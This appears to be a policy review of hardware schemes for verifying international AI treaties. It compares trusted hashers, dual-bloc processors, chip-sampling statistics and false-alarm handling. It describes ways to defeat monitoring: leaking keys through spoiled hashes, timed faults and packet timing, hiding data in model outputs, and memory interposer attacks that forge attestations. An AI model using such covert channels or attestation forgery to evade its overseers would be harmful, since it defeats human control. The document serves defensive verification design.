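Rerunning a large model takes a powerful accelerator, which few states can make. Cankaya proposes letting an untrusted accelerator do the arithmetic under the control of a small trusted device. The device gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds B's claimed answer, then compares the two answers itself, so a doctored accelerator lacks the answer it would need to fake.

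### What a doctored device could still do

B has to assume that A has packaged a spying die inside its hasher. The die can read everything that passes through the hasher, so B's protection depends on controlling what comes out.

The die could send a secret in place of a hash. A typical hash is 256 bits long, the same length as a strong encryption key, so one false hash could carry an entire key. If B were only watching the fibre, B would see the mismatch only after the key had leaked. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's scheme, describes how B can prevent this by checking every hash before it leaves the building.

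The die could also signal through deliberate faults. Cankaya notes that a device can leak one bit each time it fails on purpose, and wants the two sides to agree on how many faults should trigger an investigation. Cankaya and colleagues show that the timing of a failure can carry more, using the case of a prover who fakes hardware failures to smuggle out results. If an answer can break off at any of 8,000 points, the choice of point encodes about 13 bits. A data centre with 200,000 accelerators might have 96 genuine failures a day, and 96 faked ones would leak about a kilobit. By the same arithmetic, a hasher that chose one hash to spoil in every 8,000 could leak a 256-bit key in 20 faults. An agreed limit on faults would have to be very low to prevent this.

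A prover could also send messages through the timing of its traffic. Cankaya and colleagues propose holding outgoing traffic briefly and releasing it on a schedule. But if the prover can still vary the number of packets in each 10-millisecond window, it can send up to 19 bits per window, or about 1,900 bits a second. It could send far more by varying the order of the packets. They therefore propose fixing the number of packets per connection and their order.

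A worries instead that B will swap the die in A's hasher after delivery. The substitute could ignore some of the traffic and hash the rest correctly. B would have no reason to report the gap, so A would depend on guards, random inspections and a second hasher from someone else. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests three systems, one each from the prover, the verifier and a credible third party, with an automatic alert if their hashes differ. B would then have to alter both A's device and the third party's to ignore the same traffic.

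### A processor from each bloc

Aarne and Petrie consider a similar arrangement for their guarantee processor. Two blocs would each design and make a processor to the same specification, and every AI device would contain both. If their outputs differed, the device could lock itself. A backdoor in one processor would be of little use without a matching one in the other. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they trusted the blocs not to collude. Aarne and Petrie think that doubling the cost of security from, say, 5% to 10% would not make the idea unworkable.

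They acknowledge that this does not remove the need for shared trust. Something has to compare the two outputs, and a prover with access to that mechanism might make it report a match every time. The mechanism would need a secure enclosure that both blocs trust. They suggest this might be several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

Cankaya avoids the shared enclosure by comparing results in a guarded building. Guards can watch the fibres that enter and leave a data centre, but they could hardly watch a comparison circuit inside every accelerator. However, the system can only report on work that B has already done, whereas a processor beside each accelerator could also block forbidden work before it runs.

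Locking the device creates another danger, because a hidden trigger in A's processor could make it give a wrong answer on command, which would shut down B's accelerators. In Cankaya's scheme, a wrong answer from A's hasher would hold up a hash and start an investigation, but B's servers could keep running.

### Cost and exact repetition

The devices may be cheap. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, with parts costing less than the labour. They had not tested the design in hardware when they published it. Their simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as many. Other researchers have cleaned network traffic at the higher speed with programmable switches. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*,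 which a hardware engineering firm co-wrote, describes a pilot that combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia accelerators.

Repeating the AI work exactly is a harder requirement. If small differences between runs are normal, B can hide data in them by choosing slightly different words in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used data centre with 200,000 accelerators could leak 40 million bits a second this way, even if auditors tried to reproduce the answers. At that rate, B could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) describes another design in which neither side has to trust the other's hardware. The design measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output, since better prediction leaves less room for hidden data.

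One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition would require freezing every piece of software in the data centre. Cankaya replied that common software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's code does so even when the mix of requests changes. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that auditors can reproduce results exactly if they have the right information about the original run. The reader conceded the point for running models but not for training them, which involves long chains of dependent steps. Cankaya suggests starting with checks on how models are run and audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

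### Disagreements with no clear culprit

Some mismatches are easier to interpret than others. If the data B supplies does not produce the stored hash, Cankaya would say B has failed the check. But if a rerun gives a different answer, B may have lied about its settings, or the equipment may have a fault. Some checks also require judgement, such as deciding whether an AI answer helped with a banned activity. If software wrongly flagged one audit in 1,000, then 10,000 audits a day would produce ten false accusations. The same reader warned that a cheater could hide among such errors until the verifier learned to ignore them.

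Separate devices make some faults easier to trace than a shared chip would. If A's hasher gives a wrong answer, A has to explain the error because A supplied the device, unless B may have tampered with it. A third party's computer in the audit room would show which of the three computers disagreed with the other two. The result should not be decided by majority vote, however, because A and the third party could then release B's secrets together. Requiring all three to agree protects B, but it lets any party block a verdict by making its own computer fail.

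*If you can't trust then verify* suggests that a neutral party's computer could judge disputed cases, or that human inspectors could come to examine the data. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on an investigation that discloses more at each stage until it can attribute the problem to error or malice. The working paper treats the details as partly political and leaves them open.

### Dependence on guarded buildings

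The scheme fails if B's servers can communicate by a route the hashers do not cover, such as radio or the power lines. Cankaya would use sensors, filters and jamming to keep hidden communication below about a kilobit a second. At that speed, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, although a short answer could still get through. The audit room needs stricter protection, because A's computer handles B's model there and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room may need only about three racks of equipment, so guarding it closely is practical. Cankaya has not yet worked out how to install the computers securely or supply them with power.

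A chip that could resist attack on its own would need fewer guards. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon build one that can resist a capable state without guards, so on this view almost any strict treaty would need guarded buildings.

Guards also cannot watch a building that nobody knows about. Cankaya agrees that states would need to track AI chips to find secret data centres, but leaves that problem to others. Training spread across several sites is also hard to monitor, because the links between them carry so much data. Cankaya suggests randomly sampling that data. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier report on verification gives distributed training as one reason indirect methods are hard to make robust, and calls secure chips a good target for early research.

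### States that cannot make their own devices

Most states cannot meet Cankaya's standard even for a slow processor. Those that can would still need years to secure the chips that turn light into bits, which conflicts with the aim of installing the system in weeks or months from commercial parts.

Cankaya responds by proposing several devices from different supply chains, with as little hardware and software in common as possible. An attacker would then have to doctor all of them to give the same false answer. A state with no chip industry could buy a hasher from each rival bloc and accept a result only when the hashers agreed. That would protect it from false reports by either bloc, unless the two worked together. It would also have to check that the same OSAT had not packaged the chips in both hashers.

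## Where the approaches disagree

A state that bought devices from both blocs would still have to decide how many of them to open and how much to trust a clean result. The approaches differ on both points, mainly because they assume different kinds of cheating.

### How many bad chips a cheater needs

If inspectors open chips at random, each with probability p, they miss a given bad chip with probability 1 − p and miss all n of a cheater's bad chips with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. They therefore open at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

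Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling one device in 1,000 and calculate that this gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. The figure is right, but their footnote wrongly describes the formula as the probability that inspectors sample none of the compromised devices, which is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, or 37%. The table applies the correct formula to a treaty that covers 100,000 verification chips.

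| Bad chips | Chance of picking at least one, sampling 1 in 1,000 | Sampling rate needed for a 95% chance | Chips destroyed at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.03% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% | 300 |
| 100 | 10% | 3% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 26% | 26,000 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% | 95,000 |

If a batch contains many bad chips, a 95% chance of catching at least one requires a sample large enough to contain about three on average. The sample must be much larger when only a few chips are bad, and imaging it takes much more microscope time. If imaging a small security chip takes two weeks, one microscope would need about a thousand years to image 26,000 of them.

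Baker and colleagues suggest ways to speed up chip inspection. Inspectors could examine only the security module, or use many electron beams at once, as some mask-making machines already do. They could also take several copies of a chip, strip each down to a different layer, and photograph all the layers at the same time. This last method is good at detecting a change to the masks, because every copy would have the same fault. It is less suited to detecting a die swapped during packaging, since that die may be the only one of its kind and inspectors would see just one of its layers.

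The calculation so far holds only if inspectors recognise every bad chip they open. If they recognise a bad chip with probability q, their chance of catching the cheater falls to 1 − (1 − pq)<sup>n</sup>. With n = 1,000 bad chips, a sampling rate p of one in 1,000 and q = 0.5, the chance is 39%, and opening twice as many chips would bring it back to 63%. Aarne and Petrie would save money by doing the most thorough imaging on only some of the sampled devices. If that meant one in ten, the effective sampling rate for a Trojan that only thorough imaging could reveal would be one in 10,000, and the chance of catching a cheater with 1,000 bad chips would be about 10%.

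The formula assumes that misses are random, as when a speck of dust hides a Trojan. But the method may miss every copy of a Trojan for the same reason, as with the lookalike cells and dopant changes. If there is a 50% chance that the cheater has used a Trojan the method can't detect, the inspectors' chance of success cannot exceed 50%, however many chips they open. Spending on a second kind of imaging would then help more than spending on a larger sample.

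How much this matters depends on the violation. Baker and colleagues limit their study to AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. If a prover needed 5,000 bad verification chips to hide a project of that size, sampling one chip in 1,000 would catch at least one of them more than 99% of the time, assuming inspectors recognise it. Cankaya wants to detect something much smaller, a permitted model doing forbidden work, and considers this the hardest violation to catch. A few bad chips might be enough to hide it. Cankaya leaves open what scale of covert evasion would have serious consequences.

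A few bad chips are easier to catch if they have to sign many false reports, because auditors can sample the reports too. If one bad chip signs 1,000 false reports a day, and auditors rerun one report in 1,000 on equipment they trust, they have a 63% chance of picking a false one on the first day and 99.9% within a week. They would need separate evidence of what the accelerator did, such as a recording from a network tap, because the bad chip could have falsified its own evidence.

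The number of bad chips also depends on how the verifier handles keys. Someone who extracts a signing key from one chip could use it to sign reports for many accelerators, unless the verifier ties each key to a single accelerator and notices when the same key is used in two places.

Model theft may need only one bad chip, and that chip need not sign anything false. If one chip in 1,000 is opened, the bad chip has a 0.1% chance of being sampled. By the reasoning about covert adversaries, deterring the thief would then take a penalty 1,000 times the value of the model. With 1,000 bad chips, a penalty of 1.6 times that value would be enough. A prover worried about theft should therefore focus on supervising the packaging or on controlling what leaves the building, as Cankaya proposes, rather than on opening more chips.

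Negotiators could settle part of this disagreement by specifying the smallest violation inspectors must be able to catch, which would determine n. Finding q would take more blind trials like the one at Bochum, covering every known kind of alteration.

### Whether the back end is the weakest link

Opening a sample at the factory cannot catch tampering that happens later, and a cheater may find it easier to wait until the chips are in the data centre. Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to compromise a device: corrupt its production, divert it to a secret data centre, or secretly tamper with it in place. They think even an imperfect version of their oversight plan would probably keep production from being the weakest link.

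Aarne and Petrie's comparison of one route with the others is compatible with Cankaya's refusal to trust a rival's chip even after inspection. A supervised plant might be the hardest place to attack and still be too risky for a prover who could lose a model through one bad chip.

Ansari considers compromise of the supply chain a more serious threat from states than attacks on finished chips. A state with a specialised laboratory can edit or probe a finished chip, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible. A backdoor added during design, fabrication or packaging could spread across a whole production run.

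This argument is weaker for packaging than for fabrication. Sampling is best at catching changes to a whole run, provided inspectors can see them, and an extra die in every package would show up on the first X-ray. Changes inside the silicon are harder to see. Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that inspectors could find even analog Trojans, which use effects such as stored charge instead of ordinary logic, by stripping and scanning selected parts of a chip. They also warn that a genuine security block might be a decoy with no real connection to the rest of the chip, so inspectors would have to trace its wiring as well as identify it.

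Recent attacks on processors already in service support Aarne and Petrie's view. Many server processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected mode meant to keep a program's data secret even from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the data it sends to the separate memory modules, and it can sign an attestation about the program it is running. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Cloud customers use them for much the same reason a verifier would, to get results they can trust from a computer someone else owns.

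Researchers have broken these protections with small circuit boards that fit between a memory module and its slot. They call such a board an interposer, although it is unrelated to the wiring layer inside an accelerator's package. They have published four attacks of this kind:

- Battering RAM gives an attacker access to memory that the processor should protect. According to KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed it with the University of Birmingham, the board costs less than 50 euros.
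- WireTap records the encrypted traffic between processor and memory, and uses patterns in it to work out secrets. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, puts the cost of the equipment at about $1,000.
- TEE.fail extends this to DDR5, the newer generation of server memory, for under $1,000, as SecurityWeek reports. It also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's accelerators, which depends on the protected mode of an Intel or AMD processor.
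- DDRop makes the memory discard new data, so that the processor reads old data as if it were current. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX.

These prices cover equipment but not the researchers' time. Even so, at 50 euros each, boards for 10,000 servers would cost half a million euros, which is very little for a state. A report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, and at that speed 10,000 servers would take about 500 hours. Ansari's point that physical attacks do not scale therefore holds for editing a chip's circuits but may not hold for attacks on the connections around it. TEE.fail also requires control of the machine's operating system, which a prover already has but a thief would have to obtain.

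Intel and AMD both say they don't promise protection against memory bus interposition attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the company's earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out any fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, however, announces updates, released in December 2025, against a different attack that also needs physical access. Intel plans to drop SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but TEE.fail and DDRop also work against TDX.

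Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat these protected modes should defend against. The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company's guards and worries mostly about other customers or hackers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) takes this approach. It describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic and proposes checking which organisation manages a machine, since guarded data centres are harder to get into. That would not help a verifier, because the organisation managing the machine is the prover.

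Bellemare lists six assumptions that users of these processors must trust. One is that the design is sound. Two are about manufacturing, namely that the chip matches the design and that nobody learned its root secret while making it. The other three are that nobody with physical access can extract the secret cheaply, that computations do not leak data, and that nobody can forge an attestation. The memory attacks undermine the last three but give no evidence about the manufacturing assumptions, which the attackers did not need to break.

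If a verification chip keeps data in separate memory modules, cheating is probably cheaper at the data centre than at the packaging plant, because an attacker can add a board that intercepts the memory traffic. A small chip that keeps everything on its own die would send no memory traffic to intercept, and guards and cameras could keep the boards out. But either defence would make the packaging plant a more attractive target, because an attacker who had altered the chip there would not need to touch the server.

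The trial in which a hostile team tries to slip substitutes past inspectors at a packaging plant could help settle the dispute if a second team, with the same budget and time, tried to make an installed, guarded chip sign a false report. Comparing how much money and time each team needed to succeed would show which stage needed more protection, at least for the design tested.

### Preventing tampering or only detecting it

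Ansari's case for tamper evidence on the IAEA's model divides attackers into three groups. Companies avoiding rules or fees would mostly change software, which existing protections can in principle prevent. Well-funded groups outside government could also carry out selective physical attacks. Against these two groups, the hardware only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. States can open and edit chips in their own laboratories, so Ansari relies on inspections, cross-sections of chips and discrepancies in a registry to expose the tampering afterwards.

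Some attacks leave very little to find. According to KU Leuven's announcement, someone with access to the motherboard, such as maintenance staff, could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. The attack uses a board that sits between the memory and its slot, so the processor, its package and any tag on it would look the same after the attacker removed the board. De Meulemeester and colleagues explain that earlier boards for DDR5 had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed, and someone can install it in minutes.

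The evidence would therefore have to come from the server and the room around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices log when they are powered on and off, and that owners explain any gaps. They would also allow video monitoring by tamper-resistant cameras from a trusted party. A technician normally has to switch a server off before removing its memory, so inserting a board should leave a gap in the log. The verification chip would have to keep that log in its own storage, because a device like DDRop could hide new entries in the server's memory.

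Those who want prevention, including Petrie and Aarne with their self-disabling enclosure, do not expect it to work perfectly at first. Aarne and Petrie name three conditions under which a treaty could do without a registry of chips:

1. Every device is perfectly tamper-proof and disables itself beyond repair when someone tampers with it.
2. The devices can always block a violation, so that nobody needs the threat of punishment.
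3. There is no concern about violations on other chips.

They think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when states first rely on the technology. Until then, inspectors would have to pick devices at random and check them for signs of tampering, using the registry to find out who owns each device and whom to hold responsible for a violation.

Detecting tampering is enough only if inspectors do it before the violation is complete. If they visited once a year, a prover could start a three-month training run the day after they left and finish it nine months before they returned. The inspectors might then prove that someone had tampered with the chips, but the model would already exist. Late detection wouldn't recover a stolen model either. The IAEA bases its detection goals partly on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon. An equivalent rule for chips would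 base the time between inspections on the shortest training run that the treaty forbids. If frequent visits were impractical, the treaty would need hardware that could stop the run.

Manufacturers do sell chips designed to prevent tampering. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal processors, intended to protect critical information from sophisticated physical attacks, according to the press release in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. AMD excludes such attacks from its promises about its server processors, which suggests that the limits of their protection are partly a commercial choice. But buyers of the tamper-resistant chips have to trust AMD and its suppliers, and one of two rival states would not. Hardware that reacts to interference can also hinder honest inspectors, who might disable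 a working chip by examining it too closely.

Trials could also narrow this disagreement by measuring what share of tampered servers inspectors can recognise, and how soon, after the attacker has had time to hide the evidence. If inspectors recognised most of them within weeks, the main reasons for self-disabling hardware would be theft and states that openly leave the treaty.

### Telling a fault from a violation

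Both approaches must handle false alarms. A self-disabling enclosure that reacts to a harmless fault destroys an accelerator, while an inspector who misreads one falsely accuses a state of cheating. Cankaya compares such false accusations to the mistaken confidence before the Iraq war that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and expects an agreement to collapse quickly if the verifier treats every technical fault as deliberate. But if the verifier excuses every fault, a state can pass off cheating as a malfunction.

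Because cheating should be rare, most alarms will be false even with a good test. Suppose a check wrongly flags one sound chip in 10,000 and never misses a bad one. Among 100,000 chips with one bad chip, it would flag about ten sound chips and the bad one, so each flag would have about a one in 11 chance of being right. A second check with the same error rate would clear almost all the wrongly flagged chips, but only if the two checks fail for different reasons. Two X-rays of the same cracked solder joint would probably give the same wrong answer, so the second check should use another method.

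Counting failures is a weak test too. If 1% of 100,000 chips fail in an ordinary year, the verifier should expect about 1,000 failures, typically give or take about 30 by chance, so a prover who reported 20 tampered chips as failures would not stand out.

The verifier would learn more from the failed chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie want owners to dispose of them verifiably, for example by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. The two sides could open some of them first. By the same formula, opening 5% of the failed chips would give a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20 tampered chips, and opening 14%, or about 140 chips a year, would give a 95% chance.

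The prover might instead claim that the chips had burned or been lost. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, and an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. If a treaty treated missing chips the same way, the verifier would have to prove only that the prover had not handed over a chip, not why the chip had failed. The rule would need an allowance for real fires and accidents, but the prover could use up that allowance on purpose, so the negotiators would have to keep it smaller than the number of chips needed for a serious violation.

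Physical evidence can show that someone altered a chip but may not show who ordered the change. The prover could blame a bribed worker or accuse the verifier of planting the evidence. Baker and colleagues would also use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, which could help establish intent. They say it is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Hiding thousands of swapped chips would take many people, any of whom might talk. Swapping one die could take a single operator, so these sources, like sampling, help least against model theft.

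Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before relying on it, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. They could first run it for several months in a data centre where nobody is cheating, and record every alarm. A hostile team would then add real violations disguised as the most common faults. Both sides would learn from the first stage how many alarms to expect from an honest prover, and from the second how often their investigators could tell violations from faults.
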